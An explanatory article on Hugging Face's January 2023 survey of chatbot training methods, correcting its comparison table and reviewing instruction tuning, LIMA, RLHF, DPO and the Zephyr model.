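# "What Makes a Dialog Agent Useful?": Hugging Face's 2023 survey of how chatbots were trained

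## The blog post and the five chatbots it compared

*What Makes a Dialog Agent Useful?*, published on 24 January 2023, is a short survey of the training methods behind ChatGPT and four similar chatbots. Nazneen Rajani, Nathan Lambert, Victor Sanh and Thomas Wolf wrote it for the blog of Hugging Face, a company that hosts open machine learning models and data sets. OpenAI had released ChatGPT eight weeks earlier, and abbreviations such as RLHF, SFT, IFT and CoT had spread from research papers into public discussion of why it worked so well. The four authors wanted to explain the abbreviations, sort the papers behind them into categories, and list what nobody had yet shown. They use "dialog agent" to mean a language model that holds a conversation.

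That same month Hugging Face formed a small team, H4, to build open models of this kind. The name stands for "helpful, honest, harmless and huggy". In TechCrunch's *Hugging Face has a two-person team developing ChatGPT-like AI models*, from November 2023, Lewis Tunstall traced the team's origins to the period after ChatGPT's release, when he and his colleagues began asking what it would take to replicate the chatbot with open-source libraries and models. When the article appeared, H4 consisted of Tunstall and Ed Beeching.

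The post never mentions H4, so its connection to the team has to be inferred from people and dates. On 9 March 2023 Lambert (2023) gave a slide talk about reproducing ChatGPT in the open, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. He thanked "the RLHF team", including Rajani and Wolf as well as Tunstall and Beeching, and sent his audience to H4's page on Hugging Face for models and data. The post therefore came from people around H4 at its start, though this does not make it the team's official programme.

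### Base models, pre-training and fine-tuning

The post presupposes that training a chatbot has two stages. In the first, pre-training, developers feed a neural network an enormous quantity of text, cut into tokens. A token is a word or part of a word. For Google's chatbot LaMDA, as Thoppilan, De Freitas and colleagues reported in *LaMDA* (2022), 1.56 trillion words came to 2.81 trillion tokens, or about 1.8 tokens per word. At each position in the text the network assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, which for LaMDA had 32,000 entries. Training then adjusts the network's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, to make this quantity small:

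$$L = -\sum_t \log p(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1})$$

Here $x_t$ is the token at position $t$. The sum grows whenever the network gave a low probability to the token that came next.

This stage produces a base model, which continues text. Given a question, it may answer or it may produce more questions, since web pages contain both. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) called the pre-training objective "misaligned" in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, the paper on OpenAI's InstructGPT models, because predicting the next token on a web page is a different task from following a user's instructions helpfully and safely.

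In the second stage, fine-tuning, developers train the base model further on a much smaller set of data that they have chosen. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the model learns to imitate example responses. SFT can use the same formula as the first stage. For LaMDA, Google applied it only to the response, not to the conversation before it, so that the model learned to produce replies. Instruction fine-tuning (IFT) is a kind of SFT whose examples pair an instruction with a good response. Some qualities are hard to turn into a formula. Hugging Face's *Illustrating Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback (RLHF)*, an explainer from the month before the survey, gives creativity and truthfulness as examples. RLHF avoids this problem by fitting a reward model to people's choices between responses and training the chatbot to score well on it.

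### The comparison

The papers on all five systems date from 2022. Meta's BlenderBot 3 could search the internet and had a long-term memory. Meta put it on a public website for adults in the United States and released its weights and code (Shuster, Xu and colleagues, *BlenderBot 3*, 2022). DeepMind's Sparrow answered factual questions and showed its evidence (Glaese, McAleese and colleagues, *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements*, 2022). Anthropic trained its assistant, a forerunner of Claude that had no product name yet, on the choices of crowdworkers (Bai, Jones and colleagues, *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, 2022).

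Every yes and no in the comparison below is based on those papers. The access labels, BlenderBot 3's data sizes and evaluation criteria, the token totals for Sparrow and Anthropic's assistant, and the labelling workforce for the first two systems are Hugging Face's own entries. K, B and T stand for thousand, billion and trillion.

| | LaMDA | BlenderBot 3 | Sparrow | ChatGPT / InstructGPT | Anthropic's assistant |
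|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Google | Meta | DeepMind | OpenAI | Anthropic |
| Access | Closed | Open | Closed | Limited | Closed |
| Parameters, largest version | 137B | 175B | 70B | 175B (InstructGPT) | 52B |
| Base model | Google's own | OPT-175B | Chinchilla | GPT-3 (InstructGPT) | Anthropic's own |
| Pre-training tokens | 2.81T | About 180B | 1.4T | "Unknown" in the post | 400B |
| Web access | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No |
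| Supervised fine-tuning | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No, apart from context distillation |
| Fine-tuning data | 6.4K quality, 8K safety and 5K groundedness dialogues; 800K filtered turns | 20 data sets of 18K to 1.2M examples | 73K comparisons; 14.6K rule-probing dialogues | 13K demonstrations; 33K prompts with ranked responses; 31K prompts for RLHF | 162K comparisons; 137K human and 369K generated prompts |
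| RLHF | No | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Written safety rules | Yes | No | Yes, among 23 rules in all | No | No |
| Evaluation criteria | Quality, safety, groundedness | Quality, safety | Helpful, correct, harmless; evidence; rule violations; bias; trust | Helpful, truthful, harmless; bias | Helpful, honest, harmless; bias |
| Labelling workforce | US-based vendor | Amazon MTurk | Unnamed platform, UK residents | About 40 contractors from Upwork and Scale AI | Amazon MTurk and Upwork; also Surge AI in the post |

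Several of these entries differ from the ones that Rajani and her co-authors published. The best-known problem is in the OpenAI column. There was no paper on ChatGPT, so they filled its column with details of InstructGPT and told readers they had done so. But they list GPT-3.5 as the base model, whereas Ouyang and colleagues built InstructGPT from GPT-3. The column therefore mixes two systems, with ChatGPT's base model alongside InstructGPT's 175 billion parameters and 12.7K training examples. ChatGPT may have been much smaller. In his March slides, Lambert passed on rumours that it had on the order of 10 billion parameters and that OpenAI had spent about ten times as much as before on human annotation. InstructGPT was also not mainly a chatbot. Chat made up 8.4% of the customer prompts used for its reward model, compared with 45.6% for requests to generate text.

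Two of the ticks for Anthropic's assistant are doubtful. Hugging Face credits all five systems with supervised fine-tuning, but Bai and colleagues write that their fine-tuning "occurs purely through RL". The one exception is context distillation, which trains a model to respond as though a fixed prompt of good example dialogues preceded its input. They liken this step to simple prompting. One could defend the tick because the step involves no reward, but Anthropic collected nothing like the thousands of demonstrations that OpenAI's contractors wrote.

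The other doubtful tick is for safety rules, which the table marks for three systems. The papers support only two of these, LaMDA and Sparrow. Anthropic let its crowdworkers decide for themselves what "helpful" and "harmful" meant. Its tick presumably comes from *Constitutional AI* (2022), a later Anthropic paper that the post cites in its text and whose method uses a written list of principles. If so, this column too describes two systems at once.

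A smaller slip is "Unknown" for LaMDA's base model. Google pre-trained its own, on 1,024 chips for 57.7 days.

The row on fine-tuning data is the most misleading, because its numbers count different things. OpenAI's 12.7K are prompts with a demonstration of the desired answer. The LaMDA entry lists 6.4K, 8K and 4K whole conversations alongside 49K single turns, 40K of which come from the same 4K conversations. It omits the largest set, 800,000 turns of pre-training dialogue that Google selected from 2.5 million using LaMDA's own ratings of quality and safety, and then used for fine-tuning. The Sparrow entry is "Unknown", although Glaese and colleagues list 73,273 comparisons between responses, 23,412 of them reused from an earlier DeepMind system called GopherCite, and 14,576 conversations in which raters tried to make the model break a rule. DeepMind took its supervised examples from responses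 that raters had preferred or had judged to follow the rules.

Anthropic's entry, "150K + LM generated data", is harder to interpret. It best fits the prompts used for reinforcement learning, which included 137,000 from human conversations and 369,000 that a language model wrote. It could also refer to the comparisons between responses, which total 162,000, but that would leave "LM generated data" unexplained. On either reading, the 150K are not answers for a model to imitate.

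So a reader of the original table would conclude that Anthropic used more than ten times as much fine-tuning data as OpenAI. Count comparisons for both and the order reverses. OpenAI's contractors ranked between four and nine responses for each of 33,000 prompts. A ranking of $K$ responses contains $K(K-1)/2$ comparisons, which makes 6 to 36 per prompt and somewhere between 200,000 and 1.2 million in total. (These are worth less than the raw number suggests, since comparisons from the same prompt are, as Ouyang and colleagues note, very correlated.)

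### What the table can support

With these corrections, the table is good evidence of which methods developers were using in 2022. All five trained their models further after pre-training, and two built a working chatbot without reinforcement learning. No row contains a method that only OpenAI used, so the table doesn't explain what set ChatGPT apart. It also omits a real difference in how the companies gathered data. OpenAI took most of its prompts from customers trying out its models, whereas Google, DeepMind and Anthropic paid people specifically to hold conversations.

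It is hard to tell which design choice caused which result, because the systems differ in almost everything at once. Known sources supported 73.2% of LaMDA's responses that made claims about the world, while raters judged 78% of Sparrow's answers with evidence to be both plausible and supported. Reinforcement learning, which only Sparrow had of the two, may not explain the gap, because Sparrow also had half the parameters, a different base model and a different search tool. The percentages also measure different things, since LaMDA's covers every response with a factual claim and Sparrow's covers only answers for which the model chose to show evidence. The judges differ across companies as well. OpenAI's labellers agreed with one another 72.6% of the time, while Anthropic's researchers agreed with their own crowdworkers only about 63% of the time.

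Finding causes takes an experiment that holds the base model fixed, which Ouyang and colleagues did with GPT-3. Labellers liked its outputs more with a well-chosen prompt, more still after supervised fine-tuning, and most after RLHF. They even preferred an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to the original GPT-3 with 175 billion. The blog post's table could not have shown this last result, because its smallest system has 52 billion parameters.

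### Takeaways and open questions

Rajani and her co-authors drew three takeaways from their survey. The last is about chain of thought (CoT), the step-by-step reasoning a model writes before its answer.

1. Instruction fine-tuning needs only a tiny amount of data compared with pre-training, on the order of a few hundred examples.
2. Supervised fine-tuning uses human annotations to make a model's outputs safer and more helpful.
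3. Fine-tuning on chains of thought improves performance on tasks that need step-by-step thinking, and makes models less evasive on sensitive topics.

The blog post ends with four questions that it presents as open. The last is about red teaming, which means trying to make a model misbehave in order to find and correct its failures.

1. How much does reinforcement learning matter in learning from human feedback, and could better data for instruction or supervised fine-tuning match RLHF?
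2. For safety, how does supervised fine-tuning plus RLHF, as in Sparrow, compare with supervised fine-tuning alone, as in LaMDA?
3. How much pre-training does a chatbot need, given all these later methods, and which base models should people use?
4. How can developers systematically record the effects of red teaming, and reproduce them?

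## Instruction tuning, supervised fine-tuning and the base model

The first takeaway and the third open question both depend on how much a base model can do before instruction tuning. If it can already do most of what users want, a small set of examples might be enough to get it to do those things when asked.

### The parts of an example

Rajani and her co-authors divide instruction data into three parts: an instruction, an optional input and an output. *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners* (Wei, Bosma and colleagues, 2021), the paper on Google's instruction-tuned model FLAN, includes an example. The instruction is to translate into French, the input is "The dog runs." and the output is "Le chien court." An input and its output form an instance, and one instruction can have thousands of instances.

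The distinction between instruction and input is not strict. As Wang, Kordi and colleagues (2022) point out in *Self-Instruct*, "write an essay about school safety" needs no input, but the same request can be split into the instruction "write an essay about the following topic" and the input "school safety". Developers combine the instruction and any input into a prompt, and most then apply the pre-training objective only to the output, as Google did with LaMDA's responses.

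### Who writes the examples

Writing thousands of varied instructions by hand is slow, and people tend to come up with the same familiar tasks. Wang, Kordi and colleagues therefore had a base model, GPT-3, write most of its own training data. They and their labmates wrote 175 seed tasks, each with one instance, and put them in a pool. Then they repeated four steps:

1. Sample eight instructions from the pool, six by people and (once there are any) two by the model, and prompt GPT-3 to add new ones.
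2. Ask GPT-3 whether each new instruction is a classification task, after showing it 12 seed instructions that are and 19 that are not.
3. Have GPT-3 write instances. It normally writes the input first and then the output. For classification it starts from the label and writes an input to match, because otherwise it favours one label. (When the task was to detect grammatical errors, it usually wrote grammatical sentences.)
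4. Discard any instruction whose word overlap with an existing one is too high, or that mentions things like images which the model can't process. Discard duplicate and contradictory instances too, and add the rest to the pool.

The loop produced 52,445 instructions with 82,439 instances, many of which contained errors. When one of the researchers checked 200 of them, 92% of the instructions described a valid task, but the instruction, input and output were all correct in only 54% of cases. The fine-tuned models were scored with ROUGE-L, which measures overlap with a reference answer on a scale of 0 to 100. Fine-tuning GPT-3 on this data still raised its score on 119 unfamiliar tasks from 6.8 to 39.9, close to the 40.8 of an early InstructGPT model.

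Stanford's Alpaca made the method famous in March 2023. As Lambert recounted in *Aligning Open Language Models*, a talk from April 2024, its developers started with the same number of seed tasks, 175, and ended up with about 52,000 examples. But they had OpenAI's text-davinci-003 write the examples, then used them to fine-tune Meta's new base model, Llama. Alpaca was therefore trained on the outputs of a model that had already been through OpenAI's instruction training, whereas GPT-3 had been trained on its own. Wang, Kordi and colleagues had found that GPT-3 did 10% better in human ratings when they had text-davinci-003 rewrite the outputs in their data.

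Vicuna, the next well-known Llama chatbot, used conversations that ChatGPT users had shared through the browser plug-in ShareGPT. Lambert says these were far more varied than Alpaca's data, but he calls their legal status a grey area because many of the users had not agreed to this use.

Rajani and her co-authors arrange instruction data sets on a scale from model-written to human-written, with *Unnatural Instructions* at the model-written end, *Super-NaturalInstructions* at the human-written end and *Self-Instruct* in between. They treat recast data sets, which turn existing research data into instructions, as a separate route. But these belong near the human-written end, because the templates and most of the original data came from people.

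| Data set | What people contributed | Size |
|---|---|---|
| Unnatural Instructions | 15 seed examples, plus a few sample rephrasings | 68,478 examples; 240,670 with rephrasings |
| Self-Instruct | 175 seed tasks | 52,445 instructions; 82,439 instances |
| Alpaca | 175 seed tasks | About 52,000 examples |
| FLAN | Ten templates for each of 62 existing data sets | Up to 30,000 training examples per data set |
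| T0 | Templates from a pool of 2,073, written for 177 data sets | 62 data sets, including those kept for testing |
| Super-NaturalInstructions | Instructions for 1,616 tasks, from 88 contributors | 5 million instances |

The post describes *Unnatural Instructions* as "purely model-generated", but Honovich, Scialom and colleagues (2022) started from 15 examples taken from *Super-NaturalInstructions*. Their generator was text-davinci-002, which OpenAI had already tuned to follow instructions, so the data also depended indirectly on a good deal of human work. Of 200 examples they checked, 56.5% were correct. At the other end of the scale, the contributors that Wang, Mishra and colleagues (2022) recruited for *Super-NaturalInstructions* wrote or adapted the instructions, but they could take the instances from existing data sets or generate them from simple rules.

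Templates turn existing data sets into instructions. Many research data sets contain pairs of sentences, with a label for whether the first implies the second. *Multitask Prompted Training Enables Zero-Shot Task Generalization* (Sanh, Webson and colleagues, 2021), the paper on T0, includes a template that turns each pair into the question "If {Premise} is true, is it also true that {Hypothesis}?", with "yes", "maybe" or "no" as the answer. Sanh and Wolf, two of the blog post's four authors, worked on T0. The wording of the task matters. When Wei and colleagues trained on the same data without instructions, performance on new tasks was much worse.

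The weakness of recast data is its narrow range of tasks. Wang, Kordi and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3 on 50,000 of T0's examples and tested it on 252 requests of the kind users make, such as help with emails or code. This model did far worse than a version of GPT-3 fine-tuned on data GPT-3 had generated itself, even though that data contained many errors, presumably because research data sets contain few such tasks.

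### One method, two names

The blog post describes the relationship between instruction fine-tuning (IFT) and supervised fine-tuning (SFT) in two ways. It calls IFT "a subset" of SFT, but it also describes SFT as a later phase that developers often use for safety after IFT. These descriptions conflict because a subset of SFT can't also be the stage before it.

The first account is better. OpenAI used supervised fine-tuning as the first step after pre-training, to teach GPT-3 to follow instructions. Ouyang and colleagues told their labellers to put helpfulness to the user ahead of harmlessness when the two conflicted in training data. So the best-known SFT phase of 2022 was IFT by the post's own definition. LaMDA, which Google fine-tuned on safety data, is closer to the second account, but it had no earlier instruction-tuning stage.

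Lambert distinguished the terms differently in an April 2024 talk, saying that IFT gets a model to respond to queries and instructions, while SFT is more about learning a specific task. He added that people interchange the terms "all the time" and that this was fine. *Instruction Fine-Tuning*, a chapter of his RLHF Book, which Manning published in July 2026, gives IFT and SFT as two names for the same thing. Hugging Face's course now uses SFT for what the post called IFT. Hugging Face's *Supervised Fine-Tuning* defines SFT as tuning on a broad range of tasks at once, rather than on a specific one, which is close to the reverse of Lambert's 2024 definition.

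This was probably bound to happen, because the training formula has no term for an example's purpose, so safety and translation examples are trained on in the same way. The narrower point that SFT data can serve different ends is still useful.

### Is a few hundred examples enough?

The first takeaway is that instruction tuning needs only a tiny fraction of the data used in pre-training, on the "order of few hundreds". FLAN's training figures easily support the comparison. Wei and colleagues trained it for 30,000 steps of 8,192 tokens, or about 246 million tokens, roughly a ten-thousandth of the 2.49 trillion they give for its base model's pre-training.

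The number is harder to defend, because the post's own table lists 12.7K examples for InstructGPT and more for several others. The number could mean at least three things.

It might refer to seed tasks, and *Self-Instruct* had 175 of them. That is a fair estimate of how much people had to write, but the model then trained on tens of thousands of examples.

The figure of a few hundred might refer to examples per task. Wang, Mishra and colleagues found that performance on new tasks stopped improving at 64 instances per training task, so a few hundred would be more than enough. Adding tasks kept helping, however, up to the 757 they had. At 64 instances for each of those tasks, the total is about 48,000 examples.

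The figure most naturally refers to a few hundred examples in total, and one result supports that reading. Wang, Kordi and colleagues found that gains on the research tasks of *Super-NaturalInstructions* levelled off at "around hundreds of instructions", but gains in people's ratings of answers to everyday requests continued to about 16,000. The passage reporting this comes from a revision made after the blog post appeared, so it may not be the figure's source.

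The best evidence for small data sets came four months later. In *LIMA*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned the 65-billion-parameter Llama on 1,000 examples, with no reinforcement learning. They took 400 from the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange, 200 from wikiHow, 150 from a Reddit forum for creative writing and 50 from *Super-NaturalInstructions*, and wrote the other 200 themselves. They wanted varied prompts with answers in a consistent style. The set totalled about 750,000 tokens.

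Crowdworkers then compared LIMA's answers with those of other models on 300 prompts. They judged LIMA's answer equal or better in 43% of comparisons with GPT-4, 46% with Anthropic's Claude, 58% with Google's Bard and 65% with text-davinci-003. LIMA also tended to beat a version of Alpaca that had the same base model but was trained on 52 times as many examples. The researchers used these results to argue for the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis, the idea that a model learns almost all its knowledge and abilities in pre-training, and that later training mostly teaches it which style and format to use with people.

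Some of LIMA's smaller experiments are more persuasive than its headline numbers. When fine-tuned without any dialogues, the model failed on 15 of 42 turns in test chats. Adding just 30 example dialogues reduced this to 1 of 46. It's hard to believe that 30 dialogues taught a model to converse from scratch. Similarly, *Unnatural Languages Are Not Bugs but Features for LLMs* (2025) reports that models tuned on a version of LIMA's data rewritten to look like gibberish to people still won 48.8% of comparisons with models tuned on the original.

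There are good reasons not to read LIMA as proof that 1,000 examples are enough, however:

- GPT-4 still won outright in 57% of comparisons, since the 43% includes ties.
- Only the Alpaca comparison holds the base model fixed. LIMA's win over text-davinci-003 might owe as much to Llama as to the 1,000 examples.
- The researchers wrote 230 of the 300 test prompts themselves. A separate group wrote them from the one that wrote training prompts, but the two groups had been in "significant contact".
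- In the test of quantity, a 16-fold increase in data brought no improvement, but all of it came from Stack Exchange. More of the same kind of data didn't help, which leaves open whether more varied data would.
- LIMA was less reliable than commercial products, as Zhou and colleagues acknowledge. It responded safely to only 6 of 10 prompts with malicious intent.

Developers now use much larger datasets. According to the RLHF Book, human-written sets of about 10,000 examples, such as H4's No Robots, were state of the art soon after ChatGPT. Today large synthetic sets work best on most tasks, and about a million prompts make a good foundation for RLHF, with quickly diminishing returns beyond that. In *Lecture 1* of his course on post-training, Lambert gives rounded figures of about 10,000 instruction examples for InstructGPT in 2022, about a million for the open model Tülu 3 in 2024, and over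 100,000 for DeepSeek's R1 in 2025.

The RLHF Book notes that small datasets can still work well for plain chat, but not for harder skills like maths and code. This seems the most plausible way to reconcile LIMA with what came after, because developers now expect one model to do far more than chat. LIMA's emphasis on quality has held up better than its figure of 1,000 examples. No Starch Press' *The Craft of Post-Training* (2026) still says that a thousand carefully chosen examples will beat 10,000 mediocre ones, which doesn't rule out a million good examples beating both.

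The takeaway is right that instruction data is tiny next to pre-training data. But "a few hundred" as a total for a general-purpose chatbot was too low by a factor of ten or more even in 2022, and is too low by a factor of thousands now.

### How much pre-training, and which base model?

Unlike LIMA, *Self-Instruct* trained GPT-3 on data that the model had generated itself, apart from 175 seed tasks. Its score still rose from 6.8 to 39.9. The untuned model mostly wrote irrelevant or repetitive text and didn't stop when it should have. Wang, Mishra and colleagues had already scored 45.0 on the same benchmark with untuned GPT-3 by putting two solved examples in each prompt. The untuned model therefore already had most of the ability but needed a cue to use it.

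This supports the view that fine-tuning draws out what pre-training put in. Lambert calls this the elicitation theory and sums it up as "Base models determine the ceiling." But instruction tuning can fall well short of that ceiling. The 11-billion-parameter base model T5 scored 62.0 on new tasks after Wang, Mishra and colleagues tuned it on their instructions, and 74.3 when they trained it directly on examples of the test tasks.

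Early evidence conflicts on how good the base model must be. Wei and colleagues found that instruction tuning helped models of 68 and 137 billion parameters on new tasks but hurt those of 8 billion and below, perhaps because the training tasks used up a small model's capacity. That threshold did not hold for T5 models trained on *Super-NaturalInstructions*. After training on 757 tasks, a T5 with under a billion parameters scored 48.0, well above the 30.2 of the untuned 11-billion version. It also nearly matched a 3-billion T5 trained on 128 tasks. Within limits, more varied instruction data can make up for a smaller model.

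These experiments vary the number of parameters, but Rajani and her co-authors asked about the amount of pre-training, so the results don't quite answer their question. Answering it would take a series of base models that differ only in how many tokens they were trained on, all fine-tuned in the same way.

Developers have not treated fine-tuning as a substitute for pre-training. The survey lists pre-training totals for four of its five chatbots, all but OpenAI's, ranging from about 180 billion to 2.81 trillion tokens. Lambert now says 5 to 50 trillion tokens or more is common.

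Within weeks of the survey, developers had a practical answer to the question of which base model to use. In January 2023 the only open system in the comparison was BlenderBot 3, built on Meta's OPT-175B. Meta released Llama in February, and Alpaca, Vicuna and LIMA were all built on it. Lambert said of the open chatbots that came next that "none of this happens without" Llama and its successor, Llama 2. In the autumn the French company Mistral released a strong 7-billion-parameter base model, which H4 used for its own chatbot, Zephyr. Availability probably mattered as much as quality, since outsiders could fine-tune a model only if they had its weights.

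Recent reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, such as maths and code, is the hardest case for the elicitation theory. Lambert describes a training run on Olmo 3.1, an open 32-billion-parameter model, that took about 28 days on 224 chips. The model was still improving when the team stopped the run. He leaves open whether such training only draws more out of the base model or teaches it new abilities, and rising scores are compatible with both explanations.

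## Learning from human preferences, and whether reinforcement learning is needed

The first open question in Hugging Face's survey covers whether people's preferences can teach a model anything that good example responses can't, and whether using those preferences requires reinforcement learning. Lambert's slides from March 2023 list the second issue, "is RL needed", as a research topic.

### How RLHF works

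The case for learning from human preferences is that judging a response is often easier than writing one. Latent Space's *RLHF 201*, a podcast interview with Lambert, gives the example of a poem, which may be hard to write but is easy to like or dislike.

RLHF normally starts from a model that can already follow instructions. Developers sample two or more responses to the same prompt and ask people which is best. They ask for comparisons instead of scores because comparisons don't need a shared scale. According to Hugging Face's RLHF explainer, people with different values score responses so differently that the results are noisy.

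The developers then fit a reward model, which takes a prompt $x$ and a response $y$ and returns a single score $r(x, y)$. This is usually a language model too, though not always a large one. OpenAI used a 6-billion-parameter reward model to train a 175-billion-parameter chatbot. The Bradley-Terry model turns two scores into the probability that a person prefers the first response:

$$P(y_1 \text{ preferred to } y_2) = \sigma\big(r(x, y_1) - r(x, y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}$$

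Scores of 2 and 1 imply a 73% chance that the first is preferred. So do scores of 102 and 101, because only the difference matters. If $y_w$ is the response a person chose and $y_l$ the one they rejected, training minimises

$$L_{\text{reward}} = -\log \sigma\big(r(x, y_w) - r(x, y_l)\big)$$

This loss is 0.31 if the person chose the response with a score of 2, and 1.31 if they chose the one with a score of 1. Training adjusts the scores to better match the person's choice.

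Finally, the developers train the chatbot $\pi_\theta$ to score well, with a penalty for drifting away from the model it started as, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$:

$$\max_\theta \; \mathbb{E}\left[ r(x, y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} \right]$$

The average is over prompts and over responses that the chatbot itself writes. The average of the logarithm is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ. If $\beta$ is 0.1, a response that has become ten times as likely as it was at the start loses 0.23 from its score. Because the reward model only approximates what people like, a chatbot trained without the penalty can end up writing gibberish that gets a high score.

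OpenAI and Anthropic did this last step with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a general reinforcement learning algorithm. The chatbot responds to a batch of prompts, the reward model scores the responses, and PPO adjusts the chatbot's parameters slightly to make high-scoring responses more likely. The cycle then repeats with new responses. Generating and scoring them takes a lot of computation, and the training is fragile. Lambert's slides describe "always fighting instabilities" and give advice on how to restart a run after it goes wrong.

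### H4's attempts in 2023

H4 tried RLHF first. In his 2024 talk, Lambert recalled the excitement at Hugging Face over a pipeline that could run it on 7-billion-parameter models, perhaps even on a consumer graphics card. The pipeline saved memory with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes most of a model's parameters and trains a small number of added ones. The loss fell as expected, and the team released its method in a blog post, but weeks went by without anyone using it to train a really good model.

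Lambert blamed LoRA, which by 2024 had a reputation for making strong models much harder to produce. But LoRA is unlikely to be the whole explanation. In *ZEPHYR*, the paper on the chatbot that eventually worked for H4, Tunstall, Beeching and colleagues (2023) trained all the parameters but expected LoRA to give similar results. At least one open developer, CarperAI, also managed to use RLHF successfully, releasing StableVicuna, a good chat model trained with PPO, in April 2023.

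It was also hard to tell whether a model had improved. Paying people to compare responses, as Anthropic did, was far too expensive, so Lambert's team at Hugging Face built the Open LLM Leaderboard, which he dates to around July 2023, to get some signal and see how competing models were doing. It tested models on four multiple-choice tests of reasoning, common sense, knowledge and resistance to popular falsehoods. Developers widely adopted it, but multiple-choice tests don't measure conversation, and Lambert says the leaderboard did not show that RLHF raised scores.

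Two tests from that June came closer to what the team needed. In MT-Bench, GPT-4 scores a model's responses to two-turn conversations from 1 to 10. In AlpacaEval, GPT-4 compares the model's responses to 805 prompts with those of OpenAI's text-davinci-003, and the score is how often GPT-4 prefers the model's response.

### Direct preference optimization

Rafael Rafailov and colleagues had meanwhile published direct preference optimization (DPO) in May 2023. It starts from the fact that the penalised objective above has an exact solution. For a given reward, the best possible chatbot is

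$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)} \, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x) \, e^{r(x, y)/\beta}$$

This takes the starting model's probabilities and raises them for responses with a high reward. $Z(x)$ rescales the results so that they sum to one. Computing it would mean adding up every possible response, which is hopeless. But one can take logarithms and solve for the reward:

$$r(x, y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

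(The version that Tunstall and colleagues printed omits the first logarithm. Their training objective, a few lines later, is correct.)

The Bradley-Terry model uses only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, so $Z(x)$ cancels. Let $\rho(y) = \pi_\theta(y \mid x) / \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$ be the factor by which training has changed the probability of a response. Putting the chatbot in training in place of the ideal one then gives the DPO loss:

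$$L_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\big( \beta \log \rho(y_w) - \beta \log \rho(y_l) \big)$$

At the start of training the two models are identical, so both logarithms are zero and the loss is $-\log 0.5$, or 0.69. If the preferred response then becomes twice as likely as before and the rejected one half as likely, with $\beta$ at 0.1, the term in brackets is $0.1 \times \log 4$, or 0.14. The implied chance of preferring the right response rises only to 53%, and the loss falls to 0.63. To reach 73%, the probability of the preferred response relative to the rejected one must grow by a factor of $e^{10}$, about 22,000. If both responses are 200 tokens long, this requires raising the probability of each preferred token by only 2.5% and lowering that of each rejected token by the same proportion.

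A DPO step therefore needs only the probabilities that two models assign to two fixed responses. The chatbot generates no text during training, and there is no separate reward model.

Despite this simplicity, nobody produced a convincing DPO model for about four months, and Lambert recalled "losing hope on DPO at many times". A tiny learning rate, which sets how far each step moves the parameters, helped make DPO work. H4's successful run used a peak rate of $5 \times 10^{-7}$, a fortieth of its rate for SFT.

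### Zephyr

That run produced Zephyr-7B, which H4 released in October 2023. H4 built it on Mistral 7B and trained it in two stages, both on data from other models.

For SFT, the team began with UltraChat, 1.47 million dialogues written by GPT-3.5-turbo. The first model made mistakes with capital letters and prefaced its answers with phrases like "I don't have personal experiences", even when asked how to clean a car. The team fixed the capitals and filtered out unhelpful responses, leaving about 200,000 dialogues.

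For DPO, the team used UltraFeedback, in which GPT-4 had rated four models' responses to each of 64,000 prompts. They treated the top-rated response as preferred and one of the other three, chosen at random, as rejected. Training runs typically took two to four hours on 16 GPUs.

Zephyr's main result was a score of 7.34 on MT-Bench, ahead of 6.86 for Llama2-Chat-70B, a model with ten times the parameters that Meta had trained with RLHF on a large amount of human feedback. Much of that performance came from the base model, since Mistral's own instruction-tuned version of the same 7-billion-parameter model scored 6.84. On AlpacaEval, Llama2-Chat was slightly ahead, by 92.7% to 90.6%.

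A smaller experiment is more informative, because it holds the base model fixed. Tunstall and colleagues trained Mistral 7B in four ways:

| Training | MT-Bench | AlpacaEval win rate (%) |
|---|---|---|
| DPO without SFT | 4.76 | 30.76 ± 1.63 |
| SFT | 6.64 | 85.65 ± 1.23 |
| SFT, then further SFT on the best-rated responses | 6.19 | 78.54 ± 1.44 |
| SFT, then DPO | 7.00 | 86.07 ± 1.22 |

Each stage here lasted one pass through the data. The released Zephyr had three passes of DPO, which explains its higher score.

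Training with DPO alone, without SFT, worked very badly, partly just because the model had not learned the format of a chat. In one example, it answered a riddle about a race correctly, then kept printing the markers that separate turns in a conversation.

Further SFT on the best-rated responses is close to the approach raised in the blog post, since it turns the preference data into better examples to imitate. It made the model worse. Tunstall and colleagues write that it had no impact, but the AlpacaEval score fell by seven points, well beyond the error margins. DPO did better with the same feedback, so the rejected responses seem to have carried useful information. However, training on the best-rated responses is only one way to improve SFT data, and the best of four responses is not necessarily good.

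The benefit of DPO is also less certain than the paper suggests. The paper reports a large increase on both AlpacaEval and MT-Bench, but the AlpacaEval scores for SFT alone and for SFT followed by DPO are within error of each other. The evidence for a benefit therefore comes from MT-Bench, which has only 160 questions and for which the paper gives no error margins.

Using GPT-4 as the judge is also a problem. It had labelled the preference data, so DPO may partly have taught the model to write what GPT-4 likes. Tunstall and colleagues acknowledge that GPT-4 favours long responses and models trained on its outputs. This bias can't fully explain DPO's gains, because further SFT on the responses GPT-4 liked best lowered the scores.

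The experiment tests preference data and not reinforcement learning, since DPO "doesn't have the RL part", as Latent Space puts it. Evidence on whether reinforcement learning helps was mixed in the following months. Lambert reported in April 2024 that NVIDIA had found PPO better than DPO, and that his own experiments at the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) showed a small advantage for PPO. But Meta put Llama 3, released that year, through six rounds of SFT and DPO with no reinforcement learning. Meta used a reward model only to select responses to train on.

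### Rewards that a computer can check

The strongest evidence for reinforcement learning comes from tasks where a program can check the answer, such as maths and code. Training on them is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a name from Ai2's Tülu 3 paper of November 2024. Only correct answers earn a reward, so there is no need for a reward model to predict what people would prefer.

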